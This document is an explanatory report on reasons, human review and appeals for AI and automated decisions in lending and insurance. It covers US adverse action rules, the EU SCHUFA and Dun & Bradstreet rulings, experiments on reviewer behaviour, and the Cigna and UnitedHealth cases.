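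The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website, shows. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Bureau's position was that it should withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only if necessary to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal therefore doesn't imply that the circulars were wrong about the law. The Act and the regulation still require specific reasons, but lenders have lost an official explanation of what counts as specific when a model decides.

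### Credit reports and insurance

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, when a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. The lender must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. A borrower refused because of her rent history therefore has different rights depending on how the lender obtained it.

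The same Act covers insurance. An insurer must send a notice if a consumer report leads it to refuse or cancel a policy, reduce the cover or charge more. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a new customer is charged more if the premium is higher than it would have been had the insurer not taken the customer's credit score into account.

Suppose that premium is $900. A customer who pays $1,000 because of her credit report must get a notice, but a customer who pays $880 gets none, even if his report would be perfect, and his premium $800, without an error in the file. As with the scorecard, what the customer learns depends on the choice of comparison.

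The federal notice helps a customer find errors, but the insurer generally doesn't have to say which entry raised her premium. Many states require the insurer to give up to four main factors. When an insurer refuses a claim, state laws commonly require it to explain the refusal by reference to the policy and the facts.

### Dun and Bradstreet Austria

The leading European ruling concerns a phone contract worth €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had judged her credit standing insufficient, using an automated assessment. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

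The GDPR entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the case left open how much information the person could demand.

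The court answered on 27 February 2025, in CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

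A company can't refuse to give reasons simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This is a reasonable compromise, because a regulator can check a formula that most customers wouldn't understand.

The European right is broader than the American one because it entitles people to an account of the method as well as the reasons. But it covers only automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22, which also gives people a right to human intervention. If a loan officer reads the file and genuinely makes her own decision, the European right to an explanation doesn't apply, though Regulation B would still require her reasons.

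### Do American supervisors ask enough?

In November 2026, supervisors and campaigners disagreed about how closely examiners should check the reasons for AI refusals under a new framework, which OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework says that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. Its sample method for rating risks includes checking whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. It puts real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

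Better Markets, an American non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, replied on 23 November that the framework failed to address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS reported the criticism in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), an article based on the group's own material. Evan LeFlore, who leads the group's work on AI, asked how a bank's processes could be credible if the bank couldn't explain a refusal. He gave the OCC some credit for addressing AI at all.

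Explanations are one of the OCC's rating factors, so the criticism goes too far if it means that the OCC overlooked them. It is stronger as a complaint about consequences. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't assign fixed controls to any tier. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) says that departing from the framework isn't enough by itself to justify a formal supervisory criticism. An examiner who finds that a bank gave an applicant bad reasons still has to rely on Regulation B.

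The framework is also mainly about generative and agentic AI, so most tree-based credit models still fall under the April 2026 model risk guidance. That month, the OCC withdrew the 1997 credit-scoring guidance, which included an appendix on compliance (OCC, 2026). Lenders must still give applicants reasons, but examiners now have less official guidance on how to check those reasons.

In a submission to the House committee's Democrats in August, Better Markets (2026) proposed an "explainability floor". Before using an AI system for credit decisions, a lender would have to show that it could give specific, accurate and individual reasons for each refusal. It could not use the complexity of its model as an excuse. The lender would also have to tell applicants when AI had played a material part in the decision, and give them a way to contest errors. Better Markets says that CFPB examiners had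 already found banks using AI scoring models to refuse loans for reasons the banks couldn't explain as the law requires.

Putting the burden on the lender makes sense, because an applicant can't test a model she never sees. But the proposal depends almost entirely on its requirement that the reasons be accurate. Shapley software will produce specific, individual reasons for nearly any model, even if those reasons are wrong or misleading, so a lender could meet the rest of the standard without helping applicants. To check accuracy, an examiner would have to get a sample of refusals and the model version that produced them, change the inputs named in the letters, and see whether the decisions changed. The standard would also apply only to AI, so the examiner should separately compare loan officers' stated reasons with the evidence in their files and with their decisions on similar applicants.

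## Human review before a decision takes effect

Lenders and insurers can have a person review a machine's decision before it reaches the customer, and many laws treat this review as a safeguard. Reviewers catch some errors, but they also overturn some correct decisions.

### Every case, referred cases or the whole system

Strictly speaking, a human in the loop is a person who must act before a machine's output takes effect, such as an underwriter who has to sign every decision that a scorecard recommends. Under a referral system, as in the car loan example, staff see only the cases that the software passes to them. In a looser arrangement, often called "human on the loop", decisions take effect automatically while somebody watches the results and can step in or stop the system.

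In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, proposed 12 "sound practices" for firms that use AI, including one on human oversight. The Board gives health insurance claims as an example of decisions that a person might approve one by one, because accuracy matters more there than speed. For a chatbot that answers routine questions, it suggests that staff need to step in only when a customer becomes frustrated.

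A reviewer who signs off every file can stop a wrongful refusal, but may not notice that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled since last month. A colleague who monitors the totals would notice, but only after the bank had turned many of these applicants away. If software refers only some cases to staff, it must recognise the ones it is likely to get wrong. When a credit bureau has mixed up two people's files, the resulting score may be far from any cut-off, and the software would then not refer the case to an underwriter. A bank that relies on referrals should therefore also send staff a random sample of the other cases.

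### What a reviewer needs

The Financial Stability Board calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". To have that ability, a reviewer needs information and time. If she sees only the score and its inputs, she can do little more than check the arithmetic, so she needs the original documents and, ideally, facts that the model never had. She also needs to know what the model does badly. Clearing 200 files in a seven-hour day leaves her about two minutes for each, which isn't enough to read three months of bank statements.

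Authority means that she can change the decision herself, without asking a manager whose sales target depends on the answer.

A reviewer's incentives are easier to overlook. If agreeing with the machine takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of explanation, and the bank blames her for defaults only on loans she approved against the score, she will mostly agree, however skilled she is. The Nevada plan for benefits rulings had this flaw, because a referee's disagreement would have set off an investigation. A bank can reduce the pressure to agree by asking for a short reason for some agreements too, and by judging reviewers on the quality of their decisions instead of their speed.

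Even a well-placed reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should have led her to reject it. Researchers have also documented the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

### When review adds errors

The formula given earlier for when a check is worth its cost left out the good decisions that a checker spoils. They can matter more than the errors she finds. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, of which 5% are wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverse 3% of the sound ones:

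| | Decisions | Reversed by reviewers | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 20 | −20 |
| Sound | 950 | 28.5 | +28.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 48.5 | +8.5 |

The bank pays for 1,000 reviews and ends up with 58.5 errors instead of 50. Reviewers mistakenly reverse only 3% of the correct decisions, but there are 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and s the share of sound decisions that they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

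e × d > (1 − e) × s

which is the same as

e > s / (d + s)

If reviewers correct 40% of the machine's errors (d) and mistakenly reverse 3% of its correct decisions (s), review reduces total errors only when the machine is wrong more than about 7% of the time. At a 10% error rate, they would remove 40 errors and add 27 per 1,000 decisions. At a 5% error rate, they would have to reverse fewer than about 2.1% of correct decisions for review to reduce errors. So a bank that improves its model may find that the same reviewers now add more errors than they remove. Automation bias makes d too small, and algorithm aversion tends to make s too large. A reviewer who agrees with everything adds no errors, but the bank pays her wages for nothing and may trust the system more than it should.

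Referral can reduce the number of errors by sending reviewers the cases where errors are common. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 decisions lie close to a cut-off, and 30 of the 50 errors are among them. Reviewing only those 200 removes 12 errors and adds about 5, leaving about 43. Reviewing the other 800 as well would remove another 8 and add about 23. This assumes that reviewers are as good at hard cases as at easy ones, but Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters did worst on the riskier and more complex car loans.

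The two kinds of error may also do different amounts of harm. If all 1,000 decisions are refusals of insurance claims, the reviewers remove 20 wrongful refusals and add 28.5 wrongful payments. Leaving aside the reviewers' wages, this reduces total harm if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongful payment (28.5 / 20), as it usually does for a household after a fire.

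### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Besides the life and health insurance uses mentioned earlier, the high-risk category includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but not detecting fraud. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Developers must either build them in or tell the bank or insurer what to put in place. The people in charge must be able to:

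- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it safely to a stop.

Article 26 adds that the bank or insurer must give this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

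None of these requirements obliges a bank to have a person approve each loan. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data. It also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a bank could meet every item on the list and still have reviewers like those in the example above. The item on automation bias looks the weakest, because warning reviewers about it may have little effect.

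The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has delayed them to December 2027 for some systems, including those used in lending and insurance, and to August 2028 for others. Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, already applies. After the SCHUFA ruling, a bank whose employee merely accepts a score is still legally making an automated decision.

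### The European Commission's experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people correct biased advice. In February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the lending part, each applicant received a stake worth €4.30, which tripled in a pretend project, and then chose how much to send back to the lender. On average, applicants returned slightly more than the original stake. For the hiring part, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers.

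The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would be among the best 30%. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and its recommendations strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer 1,411 professionals from the two countries, half from banking and half from human resources, each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. They earned money based on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

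The warning did not make participants more cautious. They were as likely to follow the generic advice as the fair advice, though they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but the groups with a model earned no more than the group without one.

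Participants who decided alone favoured women, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. With fair advice this bias disappeared, and with generic advice it turned into a bias against women. On nationality, participants who decided alone favoured Germans. Fair advice did not reduce this, and generic advice also led to discrimination against Italians. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

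Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants as averse to algorithms rather than subject to automation bias. The low rate of agreement fits that description, but the discriminatory advice still shifted decisions toward what it recommended. Reviewers can therefore reject most of a model's advice and still be influenced by its bias.

The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held workshops with them. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when the guidelines conflicted with their idea of fairness. They were more comfortable with AI analysing data than judging an interview. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the machine's had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI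 interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

The participants played a game with a few euros at stake, which is very different from deciding on a real loan. Nobody told them that their job was to prevent discrimination, and they had the same six facts about each applicant as the generic model. The experiment is good evidence that people in that position won't reliably correct a biased model, but it doesn't show what they would do if they had a full file and could call to ask questions.

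### Lenders who knew more than the model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. These lenders often did have more information, because a supplier sees its customers' orders and may visit their premises. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The average supplier had over 7,000 customers, and many suppliers' own rules restricted how far staff could depart from the recommendation.

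At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit and asked them to use it to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. Departures from the recommended limits increased by 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among the rest. Suppliers with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total, and their cuts were on average much smaller than their increases.

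Over the next three months, these suppliers' customers improved more than the control group's, both in how promptly they paid and in their later credit scores. The reduction in credit risk came entirely from private companies with no public accounts or social media presence. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but won more orders. They may have accepted these risks deliberately, since a supplier profits from sales as well as from prompt payment, while the model predicted only late payment.

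Random assignment and nearly 500,000 borrowers make this stronger evidence than most. But the experiment was short, and the lenders were suppliers selling goods to their borrowers, so the result may not apply to banks. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Because the suppliers chose which credit limits to change, the result gives more support to letting people adjust a model's output when they have relevant knowledge than to making them approve every output.

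*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. According to a set of slides on the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the lender relied on staff alone until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021, then brought loan officers back in mid-2023 to decide with the AI's recommendation in front of them. The paper found that officers added more to profits when decisions drew on more soft information, meaning impressions and local knowledge that don't fit into a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

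Instructions may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question AI recommendations. The account comes from the researcher's own university, but other lenders could easily repeat the test because encouraging loan officers takes little effort.

The suppliers' extra knowledge is a plausible reason they did better than the participants in the Commission's experiment. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and neither tested whether this knowledge explains the difference in their results.

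### German credit staff and the traffic light

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow et al., 2025), a case study by a Berlin research institute and its partners, examines how such discretion works in German consumer lending, for loans of up to about €1 million. The researchers held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included staff of SCHUFA and the financial regulator BaFin.

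The banks' software showed a green light for applicants whom staff should generally approve and a red light for those they should reject. A yellow light meant the result was unclear, and the front-desk adviser then called in a risk analyst. The analyst could reassess the case largely independently of the software, which makes this a form of second signature as well as a referral.

Interviewees valued their freedom to go outside the system. One described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the data showed no income. Another recalled staff processing a home loan entirely by hand for parents on parental leave. Others told less flattering stories. One adviser's colleagues had turned down a company because a different firm in the same trade had once defaulted, and a researcher had heard of a bank that refused applicants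 who looked sound if an employee had a bad gut feeling. In the arithmetic above, cases like the first two raise d, and cases like the last two probably raise s.

The interviews also showed that some staff knew little about the software. People who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An adviser who thinks the software can do more than it can is badly placed to challenge its recommendations. Züger and colleagues found other influences, such as how a bank treats mistakes. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation.

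The researchers had no figures on defaults or wrongful refusals, and people tend to describe their own judgement favourably, so the study can't show whether the analysts improved decisions overall. It does show that a yellow light alone isn't enough for unusual cases, because the man with the severance pay would have got a red one. Many online forms make this worse because they have no box where an applicant could explain such circumstances.

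### Green's critique

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Green concludes that most research suggests people cannot reliably carry out the oversight these policies require. He considers the policies worse than useless because they give governments a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the junior employee who signed off.

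Green would let an agency use an algorithm for important decisions only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan. Before that review, the agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works.

People in automated processes can do more than correct errors. Züger and colleagues draw on a list of nine roles from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors. The roles include taking over when the system fails, slowing the process down, and treating the person affected with dignity. A reviewer who catches few mistakes might still be worth having for these reasons. But the lender then has to say which role the reviewer fills, because an employee who is there to reassure applicants shouldn't count as a control on errors.

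Costello and colleagues also found a real benefit from human review in lending, though only for borrowers about whom the model had little data. That weakens Green's general pessimism but is compatible with his demand for evidence. This demand seems the most useful part of his proposal for a bank, because a private company has no obvious equivalent of public approval but can run a trial. Before launch, the bank could run the model alone on some applications and with reviewers on others, and keep the reviewers only where they improve the results. Züger and colleagues agree with Green that nobody should be liable for a decision they have no means to influence.

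### Doubts among officials in 2026

According to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, spoke in 2024 of considering where, and to what degree, a human should be in the loop. By 2026 she and other officials sounded more sceptical. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives of the Bank and the Financial Stability Board thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

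In her 29 June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that AI's capabilities seemed to be growing ever faster. She said that relying on a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does was "unlikely to be realistic" (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*).

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that bankers, technologists and academics raised similar worries in February, speaking for themselves and not for the Bank. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time, rather than its outputs. One common misconception about AI, according to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, is that human involvement ensures effective oversight.

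These doubts apply less to most lending than to the examples Breeden gave. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that those were agents that trade in markets and agents that make purchases for consumers. Such agents may act far faster than anyone can read, while a loan application can usually wait an hour. Review is still difficult if an agent assembles the loan file in dozens of steps and the underwriter sees only the finished summary. She could then approve every case without noticing that the agent had copied the wrong company's accounts in one of them.

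### Recording overrides and judging them later

To find out whether its reviewers help, a bank needs to keep both the machine's recommendation and the final decision. For each override, it should also record the score, the model version, who changed the decision, when, and why. A code such as "income verified by payslip" makes the reasons easy to count, and a sentence of free text shows whether the reviewer chose the code honestly.

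Approvals against the score are the easier overrides to judge. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants whose average default risk the model estimated at 18%, and 22 of them (11%) default. With the earlier figures of £700 gained on a good loan and £4,800 lost on a bad one, these loans earn about £19,000. Had 18% defaulted, they would have lost about £58,000. The true default rate for such loans probably lies between about 7% and 16%, because chance affects the result in a sample of this size. The officers clearly had information that the score didn't reflect, but the bank breaks even at a default rate of about 13%, so it can't yet be sure that their overrides make money.

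When a loan officer refuses an applicant whom the model would have approved, the bank can't observe whether that applicant would have repaid. To check the officers' judgment, it would have to approve a small random sample of these applicants despite the objections. If they default no more often than the model predicted, the objections did little to identify riskier applicants.

The share of decisions that reviewers override is hard to interpret by itself. A rate near zero may mean that the model is excellent or that reviewers are inattentive. The Financial Stability Board recommends investigating both staff who approve everything and staff who override so often that something must be wrong with the system. It also recommends that people who did not develop the system monitor it after launch.

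A bank can tell a good model from an inattentive reviewer by planting errors in the reviewer's normal work. If it plants 50 files with known mistakes and the reviewer catches 20, d, the share of mistakes caught, is about 40%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Measuring s, the rate of mistaken reversals, takes far more work. To estimate a 3% rate to within one percentage point, the bank needs about 1,100 files whose original decisions it knows to be sound. This precision matters because the case for review can depend on whether s is 2% or 3%.

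The bank can use what it learns from overrides to improve the model, as the Financial Stability Board also suggests. It should use only overrides that later outcomes have supported, or the next version will copy the officers' prejudices too.

### Cigna's refusals and California's law

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused claims in bulk. A system called PxDx checked whether each claim was for a test or treatment that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor could sign the refusal without opening the patient's file. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

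Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that didn't use AI and helped it pay doctors faster. It also said that nobody went without care, because these reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still receive the bill, however. Cigna formally had the strictest form of review, in which a qualified person approves every refusal. The documents don't show how many refusals were wrong, and a code-matching rule may be right most of the time, but a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot find the cases where the rule is wrong.

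In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but let through the argument that Cigna had broken the terms of its own health plans, which left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director. The ruling addressed only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must first consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Insurers that use AI for these reviews must also let state regulators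 inspect it.

The law lets insurers approve care automatically and requires human review where errors do the most harm, which is sensible given the arithmetic above. It also requires reviewers to consider the patient's history, which demands more than a signature. However, it sets no minimum time for a review. It also leaves out many people whose large employers pay their medical costs directly, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating those plans. Where the law applies, an inspector could start by checking how long the doctor had the case open and whether he opened the patient's file, both of which insurers' computers normally record.

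## Appeals, correction and responsibility after a wrong decision

Some wrong decisions get past every reviewer, and the people they harm then have to get them changed. Suppose a British bank wrongly refuses the applicant who wanted £8,000 for a car. She has five routes, and some depend on who or what refused her:

| Route | If an officer refused her | If software refused her |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | The bank can choose whether to look again | She has a legal right to have a person look at the decision |
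| Formal complaint | The bank normally has eight weeks to reply | The same |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Free to her; it can order compensation | The same |
| Regulator | The data-protection regulator can look into errors in her data | It can also enforce the rules on automated decisions |
| Court | She can sue for discrimination or misuse of her data | She can also sue under the rules on automated decisions |

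If a credit bureau mixed up an applicant's file with somebody else's, she should start with the bureau, because the next lender would otherwise see the same error. If the bank misread her payslip, it is quickest to ask the bank to reconsider. The ombudsman is more useful for a refused insurance claim than for a refused loan. An insurer has already promised to pay valid claims, and the ombudsman can order it to do so. A bank may choose its customers, so the ombudsman mainly checks whether the bank used correct information and treated her fairly.

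If an officer refuses an applicant on a gut feeling, she has no right to a second officer's opinion. Yet the underwriters in Kahneman's audit differed by a median of 55%, so a second opinion could help her at least as much as it would help someone refused by a scorecard. A bank that wants to find its mistakes has good reason to offer both applicants the same reconsideration.

### When a score counts as the decision

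Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

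CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling, applied this to a score that one company calculates and another uses to decide on a loan. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

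The court reasoned as follows:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it affects the person significantly.
2. "Decision" has a broad meaning. It can include calculating the probability that somebody will repay.
3. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, which nobody disputed.
4. The score affected OQ significantly, because lenders drew strongly on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.
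5. A narrower reading would leave a gap. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an account of its logic, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give her one.

Conclusion: calculating such a score is itself an automated decision, and the GDPR prohibits it unless one of the exceptions applies.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the ruling as the court's first interpretation of Article 22. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties now fall on the credit bureau as well as the lender.

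The fourth step is hard to apply in practice because it makes a bureau's duties depend on what lenders do. If one bank refuses nearly everyone with a poor score and another treats the score as one fact among several, the same score is a decision for the first bank's applicants but perhaps not for the second's. The bureau may not know how each bank uses the score. An employee of the bureau can correct a wrong entry, but only the lender can grant the loan.

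OQ's case also shows how slow the courts can be. She complained to the data-protection authority in October 2018, it rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the European court ruled in December 2023. Michalsons notes that the case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether German law provides an exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts about this, because the German statute regulates the use of a score but not its calculation.

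### The right to ask for a person

The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the directive's Article 18, which Lawplayer reproduces, a borrower can ask for human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This means an explanation, a chance to state her view and a review of the assessment and the decision. If a yellow light at a German bank sent an applicant's file to an analyst who really made the decision, she may have no rights under Article 22, but the directive still applies. It doesn't help an applicant whom an officer refused without any such processing.

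In *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, Guillem Izquierdo sees merit in these safeguards but thinks they may have a limited effect for consumers. A reviewer who has no new information may repeat the first decision, so the right to a review is most useful to applicants who can add something, such as proof of a new job.

The directive also bars lenders from cancelling an approved loan or worsening its terms because the original assessment was faulty, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

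Britain loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies make solely automated decisions in most cases, provided that they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matters to life insurers. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is *meaningfully* involved, so a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee merely clicks "approve". GLACIS (2026), a vendor's compliance guide, gives 5 February 2026 as the start of the new rules and 19 June as the start of a separate right to complain to a company about its use of personal data.

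Under the old British rule, a lender had to meet one of three exceptions before it could automate a decision. Much of the protection now applies only after a refusal and helps only the applicants who use it.

### What appeal figures can show

Few people use their right to appeal, at least in American health insurance, which has the best public figures. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that patients appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, and that insurers reversed 44% of those appealed.

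KFF also studied Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own insurance. In 2023 these insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

People appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, so successful appeals amount to about 9.6% of all refusals. The success rate doesn't show what share of all the refusals were mistakes, because people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a lot at stake or a doctor's office willing to do the paperwork. Others are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. Some reversals also follow new evidence, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the file as it stood. The figures don't show whether the 2.8 million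 or so people who didn't appeal had good cases.

The inspector general of the US health department avoided this problem in a 2022 report by sampling refusals whether or not anyone had appealed. Reviewers examined 250 refusals of advance approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They concluded that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be from about 9% to 17%.

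Combining the two sources gives a very rough estimate of how many wrong refusals appeals miss. If the inspector general's range still held in 2023 and every successful appeal corrected a mistake, between almost 0% and about 8% of the refusals that people did not appeal would have been wrong. At 4%, more than 100,000 wrong refusals would have gone uncorrected.

Neither source separates refusals by people from refusals by software, so we can't tell from them which makes more mistakes. An insurer could find out by reviewing a random sample of both kinds of refusal, including those that nobody appealed. A lender can go further than an insurer by checking whether borrowers who got a loan on appeal eventually repay it.

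### The nH Predict lawsuit

The same difficulty affects a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. The estates of two patients sued the company in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). The case concerns nH Predict, a program that uses records of earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

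The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for nursing-home care against the advice of patients' own doctors, and that employees who departed from the estimates faced discipline. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, but that more than 90% of the refusals they appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide to planning a patient's care and that physicians decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria.

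Even if the allegation is true, the 90% is the success rate of appeals and doesn't establish the program's error rate, though commentators often repeat it as one. Of 100,000 refusals, 200 would lead to appeals and 180 of those would succeed. The other 99,800 refusals might include very few mistakes or a great many.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, since its policy documents said clinical staff would make these decisions. He also excused them from the usual requirement to complete Medicare's appeals process before suing. He did not decide whether the program was inaccurate or whether it had replaced physicians' judgement.

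Staff of a US Senate subcommittee obtained records from UnitedHealth and reported in October 2024 that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The cause of the rise is less well documented. UnitedHealth was automating parts of the process at the time, but it could also have changed its criteria or received weaker requests.

### Rerunning a model and rereading files

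Once somebody finds a fault, a bank can usually correct a model's past decisions much faster than a loan officer's. Suppose a scorecard counted student loans twice for 18 months. The bank corrects the formula, reruns it on the 20,000 applicants it refused in that time, and finds 1,400 who should have passed. If a loan officer misread self-employed people's accounts for three years, somebody has to reread her files. At 200 files a year and half an hour each, that takes 300 hours, and a second reader might disagree with the first about many of the files.

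Rerunning applications through a corrected scoring system requires the applicants' original data and covers only the automated part of the process. If the faulty score sent an applicant to an underwriter who then refused her, a person has to judge whether a correct score would have changed the underwriter's decision.

Compensating the 1,400 applicants is harder than finding them. Some no longer need a loan. Others borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and an applicant who paid 18% interest instead of 10% on £8,000 over three years lost about £1,100. The bank can calculate that sum, but it can't easily estimate the loss to someone who turned down a job because she had no car.

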